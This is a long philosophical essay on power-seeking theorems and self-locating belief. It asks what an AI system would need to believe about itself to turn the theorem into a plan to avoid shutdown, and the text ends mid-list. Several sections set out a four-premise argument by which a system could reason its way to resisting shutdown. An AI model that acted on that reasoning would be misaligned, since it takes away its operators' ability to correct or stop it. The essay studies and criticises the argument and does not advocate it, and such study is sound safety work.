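# Self-location: when a general theorem about agents becomes a system's own strategy

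## What does the power-seeking theorem say, and what must be added to make it a plan?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, serve a very wide range of final goals. For example, a machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make paperclips would each get more done if nobody switched it off. Steve Omohundro argued for this claim in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its best-known statement in 2012. Several researchers have since proved versions of it, usually called power-seeking theorems. According to these theorems, in decision problems of a certain structure, most of the goals one could write down favour actions that keep more options open, and avoiding shutdown is usually one of those actions.

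Such a theorem covers every agent in a class of problems and mentions none in particular, so a computer could store the whole proof without having any reason to guard its power supply. To use the theorem in a plan, the system must also take itself to be one of the agents the theorem covers. This step is a case of self-location, which means taking a description of an agent or a situation to be about oneself, here and now. The size of the step depends first on what the mathematics already supplies.

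### States, rewards and the off switch

The central result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021). The paper uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is near 0, only the next step matters, but as it approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. At exactly 1, policies are compared by their average reward over an endless run.

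A policy maps each state to an action. A policy is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy collects more discounted reward. The model represents shutdown as a terminal state, a state that every action leads back to. In the video game Pac-Man, which Turner and colleagues use as an illustration, the "game over" screen is such a state.

This model of shutdown is odd. The policy still specifies an action in the terminal state, every action there has the same result, and the state's reward keeps arriving at each step. Shutdown in an MDP is therefore another state the agent can occupy, and some reward functions give it a very high reward. The formalism does not represent the machine that runs the policy, or the end of that machine.

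Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal policy can do from there, on average over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at state s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being at s, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The terminal state then has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose either of two states to stay in forever has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

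The measure of power depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one rewards being in the shutdown state, then that state has maximal power. Turner and colleagues count permutations to get a comparison that does not depend on this choice.

### What "most reward functions" means

A small example shows how the count works. A machine can start by shutting down or by opening a door to a corridor. From the corridor, it can go to room A or room B and stay there. The three end states are therefore off, room A and room B. We assign them the long-run rewards 3, 2 and 1 in every possible order.

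| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Open the door |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Open the door |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Open the door |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Open the door |

Shutdown is best in two of the six orders, and the door is best in four. The six rows form what the paper calls the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all versions of it made by reassigning its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues liken the comparison to a vote among the members of an orbit. An action tends to be optimal over another if, in the orbit of every reward function, at least as many members favour it as favour its rival. This definition allows ties, so showing that strictly more members favour the action requires an extra condition.

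The table shows why the door wins. Swapping the rewards of "off" and room A turns the first row into the third and the second into the fifth, so each order in which shutdown is best has its own partner in which the door is best. The door is therefore best in at least as many orders as shutdown, and the two unpartnered rows, in which room B has the top reward, give it the majority. The general proof works the same way. If the long-run outcomes behind one action contain a relabelled copy of those behind the other, the relabelling turns every assignment of rewards that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. (A side condition keeps the outcomes being compared separate from all the rest.) The margin grows with the number of rooms, and with ten behind the door, shutdown is best in only one order in eleven. In Pac-Man, where staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, most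 reward functions make it better not to die at once, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

The result holds only if the agent is far-sighted. If only the next reward counts, and rewards are equally likely to fall on any state, the corridor and the off state are equally likely to be the best choice.

The theorem also has a stronger implication for shutdown than for other states where an agent could remain. Turner and colleagues prove that policies which maximise average reward tend not to end up in any one given state. A robot that tends not to idle for ever in the middle of a room may still pass through it. But an agent can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so if it tends not to end up there, it tends never to enter.

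The action that leads to more power is sometimes optimal less often. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues build an environment where one action leads to a state with three long-run options and the other leads to a state with only two of the same three. The first state has power 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Yet with random rewards, moving to the first state is optimal only a third of the time, because for most reward functions it is a detour on the way to the other two options. The link between power and optimality is reliable when each action closes off the options the other leads to. Shutdown is usually a choice of that kind.

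### The agent in the theorem is a lookup table

In the third row of the table, room A has the highest reward. The optimal policy is to open the door at the start, go to room A from the corridor, and then stay there. The agent consists entirely of these instructions. They include no reward function, no map of the building, no concept of being off, and no reference to the machine that will carry them out. The mathematician uses the map and the rewards to compare policies. The theorem would still hold if the policy were just a list stored on a punched card.

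The theorem can therefore be true of a system that represents nothing, so we can't infer from it what a system knows. Turner and colleagues come close to this point in their appendix on limited agents. They note that there is a policy under which the reader picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They also describe an environment with two branches. The left branch has two end states that are easy to find. The right has three, but two of them can each be reached only by one specific action out of 10^(10^10). The right branch offers more power on the original definition, but the left offers more to an agent that has learned the environment by trial and error, because it won't find those two actions in any reasonable time.

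A more realistic definition of power replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows of. With uniform random rewards, the power of the starting point is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach three of the five end states, and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five. A position's power therefore depends on what the system can find there, but the definition still does not require the system to know that it is the one in that position.

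### By selection and by reasoning

There are two quite different ways in which the theorem can bear on what a system does.

Suppose an engineer tries out many policies in the small building, scores each by the rewards in the third row, and keeps the one that does best. That policy opens the door. It avoids shutdown because avoiding shutdown scored well, and an engineer who knows the theorem can expect the same for most other ways of assigning the rewards. This is conduct by selection: training or evolution kept it, whether or not the system represents why. (How far the mathematics carries over from optimal policies to trained ones is a separate matter, with theorems of its own.)

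Conduct by reasoning is what a system infers from general knowledge together with beliefs about its own situation. Here the theorem, or some rough version of it that the system picked up from its reading, is itself one of the premises. Written out, the argument needs at least four:

1. In decision problems of a certain structure, most reward functions make it better to avoid the shutdown state.
2. The present situation has that structure.
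3. The agent in this situation is this system, and these outputs are its actions.
4. This system has an aim that shutdown would frustrate.

The conclusion is to produce whichever outputs avoid shutdown. An outside observer might not be able to tell the reasoner from the policy that the engineer kept, since both open the door. In a new building, however, a lookup table has no entry for a switch that wasn't in the old building, while a system that holds these premises only has to recognise that the switch can shut it down.

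Mathematics supplies only the general theorem. To apply it, a system also needs the empirical belief that its present situation has the right structure. This belief is fairly demanding, because the system has to represent that some state is inescapable, that one of the available actions leads there, and that other actions lead to more states. Turner and colleagues proved their results for finite problems in which the agent sees the full state, and they warn that most real tasks are only partly observable. A program that answers questions in a chat window may have no output that affects whether it keeps running, in which case the theorem is true but does not apply to the program's situation.

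The premise that the agent is this system is of a different kind, because one can know every general fact about a situation and still lack it. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, borrow an illustration from analytic philosophy. In it, the actor Brad Pitt has amnesia and no longer knows his own name. He reads in a newspaper that a film star called Brad Pitt is seriously ill and needs medicine every day. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be the man in the story. More details about the illness or the dose would not change this.

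Berglund et al. use the case to define situational awareness in language models. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like itself, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and holds all this as self-locating knowledge. Berglund et al. explain in a footnote that the last condition allows a model to go from knowing that "these models would get high scores by outputting y" to outputting y itself to get a high score.

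That inference requires knowing which agent you are and which actions are yours, and the two are easy to confuse. The amnesiac has to work out which man in the newspaper he is, but he always knows which hands are his. A program might lack both kinds of knowledge. It might represent that a certain model is due for shutdown tonight without connecting that model to itself. It might also treat the text it produces as just more writing, without representing that producing the text is an action in the situation described. The premise therefore has to mention the outputs as well as the agent.

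The example also separates reasoning from selection rather neatly. Imagine that the amnesiac's hand still goes to the bathroom cabinet every morning out of long habit. He takes the medicine, he benefits from it, and the thought that he is Brad Pitt plays no part. (Some philosophers doubt that such a thought is needed even for deliberate action, a dispute that concerns first-person thought in general.)

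### What the aim premise does to the theorem

The remaining premise, that this system has an aim which shutdown would frustrate, is a substantive assumption, and it is not enough to establish that the system will try to avoid shutdown. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from what would help with a wide range of goals to what many intelligent agents will pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates these two claims, calling them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, a system with an aim that shutdown would frustrate has a reason to avoid shutdown, but it will decide to do so only if that reason outweighs whatever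 else it values, which might include doing what its operators ask.

Once a system holds the aim premise, the theorem adds very little to its planning, because "most" describes a population of goals and the system can plan from its own. Suppose the machine's rewards are those in the second row of the table: 3 for off, 1 for room A and 2 for room B. Then shutdown is best, and the fact that four other orders favour the door gives this machine no reason to open it. If its rewards are those in the fifth row, the door is best, and the machine can work that out from that row alone.

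The theorem is useful when a system is unsure what its aim is. Suppose the machine gives each of the six rows an equal chance of being its own, and expects to find out in the corridor which one is. Opening the door is then worth 8/3 on average, because the machine will be able to pick the better room, and shutting down is worth 2. If it never finds out, it has to choose a room blindly and the door is also worth 2, so keeping options open helps only a system that will later know which option it wants.

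Adding a second off switch in the corridor yields a stronger premise. The machine can now open the door and still reach all three end states, so in the long run opening the door is at least as good under all six preference orders over those states and strictly better under four. A system could use this premise without any view about its own aim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves the general version. It uses decision trees instead of MDPs. These are finite sequences of choices and chance events that end in outcomes, and the agent maximises expected utility over those outcomes, which it may rank in any way. On the paper's simplest definition, one position gives more power than a second if the agent could bring about from the first every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the second, and some others. An agent with randomly generated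 goals is then more likely than not to choose the first.

Survival is a special case, given what Tarsney calls a modicum of idealisation. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent can do nothing too, so survival keeps open every prospect that destruction offers. The idealisation matters for a system that reasons about itself, because the system has to assume that lying idle while running is equivalent to being off, and that switching off later is as good as switching off now. An agent that aims to be off by midnight, or to stop when its operators press the button, would reject both assumptions.

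### Does the count predict anything?

Thorstad's main complaint about the theorem is that counting permutations is "motivationally inert". He uses the environment that opens Turner and colleagues' paper, which has a shutdown state, a room on the left and a room on the right. His agent values shutdown at 3, the left room's two inner states at 2 each, the right room's inner states at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. If these values were rearranged, it might go left or right instead, and more rearrangements favour staying on than shutting down. But Thorstad argues that the agent maximises the values it has, not rearrangements of them.

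He considers the most natural defence, that the agent was lucky. Had its designers trained it slightly differently, it could easily have ended up with one of the other permutations, most of which avoid shutdown. He answers with an everyday example. When an old lady wants to cross the street, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a valid permutation, but he could not easily have been a person with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but barely changes the chance that he commits a crime. He argues that a superintelligent system with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data would be in the same position. The many worse permutations do not figure "in her current psychology, or in her cognitive development" in a way that would push her towards disaster.

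The two halves of that phrase correspond to reasoning and to selection. The objection seems right about reasoning, and it agrees with the table, which showed that a system that knows its own aim gets no guidance from the aims it might have had. The objection is less decisive about selection, because selection depends on how training actually distributes goals. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that their "most" gives every permutation equal weight, and that some may be much more likely in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's example of the old lady shows that equal weights can be badly wrong for a well-brought-up human being, but neither the example nor the theorem shows what the right weights are for a trained network.

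His other case, Dreamland, is an objection to the counting of states. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, each reachable from every other in one step. An agent that enters Dreamland never leaves. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of whatever lies behind the other doors, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. In the small building, splitting "off" into three connected states and leaving the two rooms as they are is enough to produce this result. Of the 120 ways to distribute five different rewards, 72 put the highest one in an off state.

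Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then the danger can be easily fixed by telling agents that Dreamland exists. If they object that any sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them alike, then the number of states an option leads to doesn't matter, and they can no longer argue that agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state.

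The second reply looks better, but it relies on an assumption about aims, which the theorem was supposed to do without. The assumption, which is plausible, is that most aims anybody would give a machine distinguish between a cured patient and a dead one, but not between one idle pattern on a chip and another. To recognise the structure of its situation, a reasoning system must therefore do more than notice that a choice can't be reversed. It must also group the possible outcomes the way its own aims do, so the structure premise and the aim premise cannot be settled separately.

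Thorstad has a simpler objection about scope. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. They also define power as the ability to achieve goals in general, which an agent might want for a good cause such as saving the whales.

Tarsney wrote partly in answer to an earlier version of these criticisms, Thorstad's working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He agrees with much of it but wants to save what he calls a grain of truth. His random agents represent our ignorance of an agent's goals, and he does not claim that real systems have goals that are close to random. He shows that if a position widens the range of achievable prospects in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, an agent with random goals prefers it with probability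 1, not just in a majority of cases, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

But many choices are not like that, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover them all. The choice in his proof can be illustrated with three outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The other path lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the other two perfect (worth 0, 1 and 1) takes the first path, because its expected utility is 1 there and 4/5 on the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and the other two worthless takes the second path, where its expected utility is 3/5 rather than 1/2. Which path offers more power therefore depends on what the agent values.

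Tarsney expects the theorems to be most predictive when an agent has a real chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive on almost any ranking of outcomes. The theorems may predict little in a crowded world, where bids for power are risky and rule out other good things. He also sets aside agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. If agents can have such aversions, no instrumental goal is certain to attract all of them, although he suspects that the weaker results, which say only what is more likely than not, would still hold.

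Turner became one of the theorem's sharper critics, though he objected more to how people use it than to its mathematics. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal introduction to the result. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the aims that people intend. He called the post's picture of reward cripplingly unrealistic. In the theorem, the reward function defines which policy is optimal, whereas in actual training, reward is a signal that adjusts a network after each attempt. The resulting network need not pursue reward or represent it.

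This weakens the route by selection, because counting which policies would be optimal does not show which ones training finds. Turner's follow-up work accordingly moved away from optimal policies. The route by reasoning also becomes harder, because a system that knew exactly which reward its developers had used could not infer its own goals from that alone. It would have to learn in some other way whether shutdown would interfere with any of them.

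## Must an agent think of itself as "I" in order to act?

Philosophers have argued about self-location for decades, mostly by discussing the word "I". This word is an indexical, meaning that its reference depends on who uses it, just as the reference of "here" and "now" depends on where and when someone uses them. A first-personal thought, often called *de se* (Latin for "about oneself"), is one that the thinker would naturally express with "I". Many philosophers believe that such thoughts have a special connection to action. Some believe that nobody could act without them, which would mean that a system without first-personal thoughts could not act.

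### The shopper, the amnesiac and the two gods

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but he never caught up. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

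It is hard to say what new belief made Perry stop. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief that John Perry was making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical "I". Perry points out that "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain his stopping just as well if he also believed "I am de Gaulle". Using his own name seems better only because we assume that people know their own names. Descriptions have the same problem. If he had thought that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed that he was that philosopher.

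The same thing happens with times and places. A professor who wants to be punctual knows that a meeting starts at noon, but sits in his office until he comes to believe that it starts now. A lost hiker who wrote the guidebook to the area knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake, but stands still until he believes that this is Gilmore Lake. Perry calls the indexicals in such beliefs essential because replacing them destroys the explanation of the person's action, "or at least requires certain assumptions to be made to preserve it". The qualification matters because an explanation can rest on an assumption that the agent does not believe.

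Perry had given a starker case in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the library at Stanford. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and still does not know who or where he is. In 1979 David Lewis went further and imagined two gods who know every impersonal fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that someone can know all the impersonal facts and still not know everything, because each god would know more if he learned which one he was.

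The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two kinds of argument in these examples. In an argument from ignorance, someone has all the relevant impersonal knowledge and still lacks something. In an argument from difference, two people (or one person before and after a discovery) have the same impersonal beliefs but behave differently, so their beliefs must differ in some other way. Lewis's example of the two gods is a fairly pure argument from ignorance. It is a good one, but it shows little about action, because both gods are already throwing things. Lewis doesn't say whether they do it deliberately. Still, nothing in the story suggests that a god who can't tell whether he throws manna or thunderbolts would have to stop.

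The shopper's change of course bears more directly on action, but it is only one case. It takes further argument to show that every action needs a first-personal belief, as this one did.

### Explaining an action without "I"

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued against that further step in their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*. *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever 2017) develops the argument and answers their critics. In their main example, François ducks under a table just before someone shoots at him. They compare two explanations, which go roughly as follows.

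| | With "I" | Without "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Someone is about to shoot François. I am François. So someone is about to shoot me. | Someone is about to shoot François. |
| Desire | That nobody shoots me. | That nobody shoots François. |
| Belief | If I duck, the shot will miss me. | If François ducks, the shot will miss him. |
| Action | I duck. | François ducks. |

Anyone who thinks action requires first-personal thought must say that the right-hand column leaves something out, but Cappelen and Dever think it is complete. They add an explanation in which Herman's beliefs and desires don't mention him at all: he believes that Nora is in danger and that closing the door will make her safe, he wants her not to get hurt, and he closes the door.

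The obvious worry is that a bystander, Anais, could have every belief and desire in the right-hand column and yet run for help rather than duck. Cappelen and Dever answer with what they call the action inventory model. An agent's impersonal beliefs and desires produce impersonal intentions, such as the intention that François duck. The agent also has an inventory of actions it can perform. When it notices that an intention matches an item in the inventory, it acts. If nothing matches, it doesn't act on the intention. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anais's, so he ducks and she doesn't.

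Ofra Magidor made essentially the same point in 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*. In her version, hard-wired physiological constraints explain why two people with the same beliefs act differently. For example, Jack runs by lifting Jack's legs, and Jill runs by lifting Jill's.

Cappelen and Dever oppose the claim that action without first-personal thought is impossible. A single possible agent that acts without such thought would refute it, and they do not claim that humans act this way. They offer several candidates. One is a chief executive so absent-minded that he never knows where he is or where his beer is, but whose assistants monitor his brain and bring him whatever he wants. Another is Apple, which acts on its beliefs about the phone market even though there may be no representation of the company as itself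 in its files or in the minds of its staff.

The most instructive candidate is a robot called Robbie. Its builders hard-code some basic movements, then give it cameras, microphones and a GPS receiver, which it uses to build a map with coordinates measured from the centre of the earth. Robbie appears on this map as another object, labelled R. To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R, runs the movements that close the gap between R and the book, and uses the robot's arms to carry the book to the table. Finally, the builders add a set of target maps, and Robbie acts to make the world resemble them. Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie acts without knowing which object it is.

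They think their opponents commit a fallacy of overrepresentation by assuming that an agent must represent whatever its success depends on. To catch a fly ball, a fielder has to run so that a certain derivative of the ball's apparent angle stays constant, but it doesn't follow that fielders have beliefs about derivatives.

If Robbie's behaviour counts as action, it seems to refute the strong claim. But R differs from the other labels on the map, because the movement programs refer to it and the builders have connected those programs to the robot's own motors. If someone swapped the labels of the robot and a lamp, the robot would set off to close the gap between the lamp and the book. The inventory model relies on a similar connection, and it works smoothly when the belief and the inventory pick out the agent in the same way. Suppose François is the man in the grey coat but has forgotten what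 he is wearing, and he hears that someone is about to shoot the man in the grey coat. He may form the intention that the man in the grey coat duck, but his inventory lists "François ducks", so he won't notice the match.

Cappelen and Dever anticipate part of this. They say that if "first-personal" means whatever kind of belief is enough to produce action, then action does require first-personal belief, but the claim is an empty definition. Their point is fair, but it doesn't settle what to call a label with this special connection to the motors.

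### Millikan's active self-name

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Millikan agrees with Perry that a person has a special way of thinking of herself and that it is essential to action, but she denies that it is indexical. An indexical has no constant referent, so context has to supply one. If a postcard reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", you have to look at the signature to find out who is leaving. But Millikan's inner term for herself always refers to Millikan, so it behaves like a name.

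The term is special because it connects directly to the agent's abilities, so that under this name the agent knows how to move the person named. Millikan called it an "active self-name" in 1990, a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In her example, a kindly guard tells a prisoner that the trigger for the cell door is right under the prisoner's left index finger. To escape, the prisoner doesn't need to perceive anything, only to know how to press that finger down.

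Robbie's R is an active self-name, or close to it. Robbie therefore shows that an agent could act without an indexical, but not that it could act without anything that plays the role Perry gave to "I". To show that, Cappelen and Dever have a simpler design with no R, in which some of the robot's arms have fixed locations. The program can then track only outside objects and trigger a movement whenever a book turns up at certain coordinates. The arms are at those coordinates, but the robot doesn't represent this. However, the robot depends on its surroundings staying as its builders expected, and would go on grasping at the same coordinates if someone moved it across the room.

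Millikan also notes that a person can have other names for herself that aren't connected to her abilities, because she hasn't recognised them as her own. Someone can likewise think of Cicero and of Tully without knowing that they are the same Roman. On this view, the shopper and the amnesiac have not identified an ordinary name or description of themselves with the active one.

### Can the same attitudes lead to different actions?

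José Luis Bermúdez tried to prove that an explanation like the one in the right-hand column must be incomplete. As Cappelen and Dever set out his argument, an explanation is incomplete if some agent could have every attitude it lists and still not act. An agent could have every attitude in François's list but believe that she is not the person it mentions. She wouldn't act, so the list is incomplete.

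Cappelen and Dever reply first that the argument does not apply to Herman, since his reasons for closing the door do not mention him. They also think its standard for a complete explanation is too high. Alex wants water, believes there is water in the glass and picks it up. Her belief and desire explain this, even though she would not have picked up the glass if someone had tied her to the chair. Explanations of action assume normal conditions, and Bermúdez would need to show that confusion about one's own identity is normal. In a parody of his reasoning, they point out that Alex would also leave the glass alone if she believed that lifting it would cause the torture of everyone on earth, so any explanation that does not mention torture would be incomplete.

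The parody seems right about most everyday action. When we explain what people do, we assume they don't hold some strange belief, and it would usually be strange for François to doubt whether he is François.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Daniel Morgan objected to Bermúdez for a different reason in 2019. Bermúdez assumes that an agent could have all the attitudes on the list and still doubt that she is the person they mention. But if François's beliefs contain an active self-name, the doubt amounts to thinking "I am not me", which is barely coherent. Bermúdez has not ruled out that the attitudes on the list contain such a name.

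Morgan does, however, think that a similar argument succeeds for "now", because no non-indexical element of thought could plausibly play the same role. Perry's example of the professor suggests why. An active name for a person can keep the same referent for life, so it has to be linked to that person's muscles only once. A name for noon on Tuesday would have to be linked to the professor's legs for just that moment and would be useless afterwards.

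The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument has the same weakness as Bermúdez's standard, since paralysis or weakness of will can stop an agent from acting whatever attitudes it has. A sceptic could also point to an alarm clock, which has no permanent name for the present but rings at the right time because its counter changes. One could call the counter an indexical, though Millikan holds that no thought works the way "now" does. Whatever we call it, an agent needs some state that changes as time passes in order to act at the right time, but it doesn't need one to move the right body.

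Dilip Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, concedes that the shopper does not reveal anything peculiar to "I" and bases his argument on something else. Cappelen and Dever had invented a different shopper, who is looking for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess, and who keeps walking past Superman. This shopper also changes course when he realizes that Superman is Clark Kent, but none of his first-personal beliefs change.

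Ninan thinks another of Perry's examples does better. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear starts to chase Al. Al has a belief he would express as "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", and he wants the bear to leave. We expect him to roll up. We seem to base this on a general law that, other things being equal, anyone with that belief and desire will have a motive to roll up.

On the traditional view, what a person believes is true or false for everyone alike, and other people can believe it too. For Betty to share Al's belief, hers must therefore be true in exactly the same circumstances, namely if Al's rolling up would make the bear leave. She could express such a belief as "If you roll up, the bear will leave", or refer to Al as "Al" or "the man in the red hat" instead. None of these beliefs gives her a motive to roll up herself. So the law is false if the traditional view is right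 about Al's belief.

Beliefs about Mark Twain don't cause this trouble. Carl believes that Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira and wants to visit it, so he is motivated to go to Elmira. Diane can have a belief that is true in the same circumstances and motivates her in the same way. Ninan hypothesizes that for a great many first-personal beliefs, nobody else can have a belief that matches in both respects. Lewis proposed that the content of Al's belief is a property, which Al and Betty can each ascribe to themselves. Perry kept the traditional contents and added a separate kind of mental state to explain behaviour.

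This is probably the best evidence that first-personal beliefs are distinctive, but it is not an argument that every action needs such a belief. Ninan acknowledges this, and he sets the stronger claim aside, though he finds it interesting and "not wholly implausible".

Ninan objects that although only François can perform the action "François ducks", Anais is also able to duck, and the action inventory doesn't explain why she doesn't. Cappelen and Dever answer that there are many ways to sort actions into types, and that no theory of belief and desire will predict all of them. For example, two people with the same beliefs and desires might not both do something dangerous, because one may be a coward. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever also offer nearly the pattern Ninan wants. If we delete the agent's name from the beliefs, François, who thinks François is in danger, matches an Anais who thinks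 Anais is in danger, and we can expect both to duck.

This reply seems adequate for an observer who wants to predict behaviour. But the observer has to know which name to delete from each person's beliefs, and the method assumes that each agent's own name already has the right connection to its behaviour.

In 2018 Stephan Torre gave a case in which two agents have the same inventory of available actions. David's trousers catch fire while Susan stands nearby. He stops, drops and rolls, and she runs for the extinguisher. Suppose that, unknown to Susan, her neurons have a wireless connection to David's motor cortex, so she too can make David stop, drop and roll. She still won't do it. Torre argues that the natural explanation is that she doesn't believe this is one of her own available actions, and that such a belief would be first-personal.

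Cappelen and Dever accept the case but reject the explanation. People sometimes do what they don't believe they can do. An ultramarathon runner may be convinced that she can't finish, yet keep running and finish. So suppose David also lacks the belief that he can stop, drop and roll. Cappelen and Dever say that he and Susan now have all the same attitudes, including first-personal ones, and yet he rolls and she doesn't. That seems too quick, since David presumably still believes that his own trousers are on fire. But the runner does show that acting doesn't require a belief in one's ability to act. Cappelen and Dever suggest that habit explains the difference. Infants flail, some movements get good results, and the child becomes disposed to repeat them, with or without beliefs about them. They admit that part of the mystery remains.

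Habit plausibly explains abilities that an agent has practised, but it is less helpful for explaining an ability that the agent learns about from a description. Suppose Susan reads in a hospital report that the woman with the implant can make David roll. She has no habit of doing this, so unless she discovers the ability by accident, she has to realise that she is the woman in the report.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several authors offer one more defence. They say that practical reasoning is about what one is to do oneself, so the intention it leads to must be first-personal. The entry notes an alternative, that François simply intends to duck. That intention contains neither "I" nor "François", and the body determines who ducks.

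Perry himself later took a similar view, arguing in "Thought without Representation" (1986) that a creature can act on its surroundings without representing itself at all. An animal that sees a berry as close and to the left can reach for it without representing what the berry is close to, because that is always the animal itself.

### Acting, and applying a truth to oneself

This debate often involves two abilities that are easy to confuse. The first is the ability to act at all. The right connection from internal state to output seems to be enough for that, as with Robbie, although a determined opponent can still deny that Robbie acts. The second is the ability to apply to oneself a truth learned in the third person. The amnesiac lacks the second ability, at least for facts about his own life, but he can still walk around the library and turn pages.

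Suppose Robbie can also read the warehouse records, and one of them states that a crate is about to fall on the robot with serial number 4417. Robbie is number 4417, and its target map shows number 4417 intact, but nothing on its map connects that number to R. Robbie can still act. It may even set off to find number 4417 and push it clear, much as Perry set off to find the shopper. But to save number 4417 by stepping aside, Robbie has to treat R and number 4417 as the same robot.

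The sceptics' simplest answer to cases of this kind is that Robbie's problem is ordinary ignorance of an identity, like not knowing that Clark Kent is Superman. This is partly right. Lingens's discovery can be an identification between two names, as Millikan holds, and we don't have to call either name indexical. But most identifications wouldn't help him. He could learn that Lingens is the man who wrote a certain book and owns a certain house, and be no closer to going home. Only an identification that involves the active name would help, which is Perry's substitution argument in Millikan's vocabulary.

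A second answer replaces the belief with a mechanism. Cappelen and Dever imagine a helpful god who sends François under the table as soon as he believes that François is in danger, and a less helpful god who waits until he also believes "I am François". Similarly, Robbie's builders could add a line of code that merges every record about number 4417 with R. Robbie would then apply such records to itself without any belief about which robot it was. This shows that a third-person truth can lead to action without a first-personal thought. But the mechanism only handles descriptions that somebody foresaw, so the extra line would do nothing with a warning about the oldest robot in the building. A mechanism that could handle any description would have to work out which ones fit R, and it would be hard to say how that differs from having beliefs about R.

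The sceptics can also point to Herman and Nora, since people often act on behalf of others. If Lingens read that Lingens was ill, he might phone a doctor out of kindness and unknowingly help himself. But if François had amnesia and wanted François to live, he might shout "François, duck!" and stay standing. Concern for a person under a third-person name is therefore enough for some actions that benefit oneself, but not for those that the person in danger must perform with his own body.

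General truths are easier to apply to oneself than biographies. If Lingens reads that people who have lost their memory should see a doctor, he can take the advice without finding out that he is Lingens, because he knows that he has lost his memory. Robbie can likewise apply a rule about any robot under a loose crate if its map shows that R is a robot and that the crate is above R. A theorem about agents is also general, so to apply it to itself, a reasoner must classify whatever its active name stands for as an agent, but it need not know its official name or its history.

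Cappelen and Dever complain that their opponents are obsessed with misidentification and return to it whatever the argument. The complaint has some force against theories of action in general. But Bermúdez had asked why he would go to collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to him that he might have won. Cappelen and Dever answer that we use our hands without first considering whether they are ours. That is true, but a raffle winner has to look at his ticket to find out that he has won.

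## How much must a planner represent about itself to avoid being shut down?

A planner is a program that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the ones with the best expected result. Unlike the raffle winner, it can sometimes act without checking whether a description fits it, because its builders have done the checking. In other cases it has to do more of the work itself. It might represent any of four things, listed here from least to most:

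1. **The effects of its outputs.** The planner has a model in which each output changes something, and its real outputs go to the motors or commands that the model describes.
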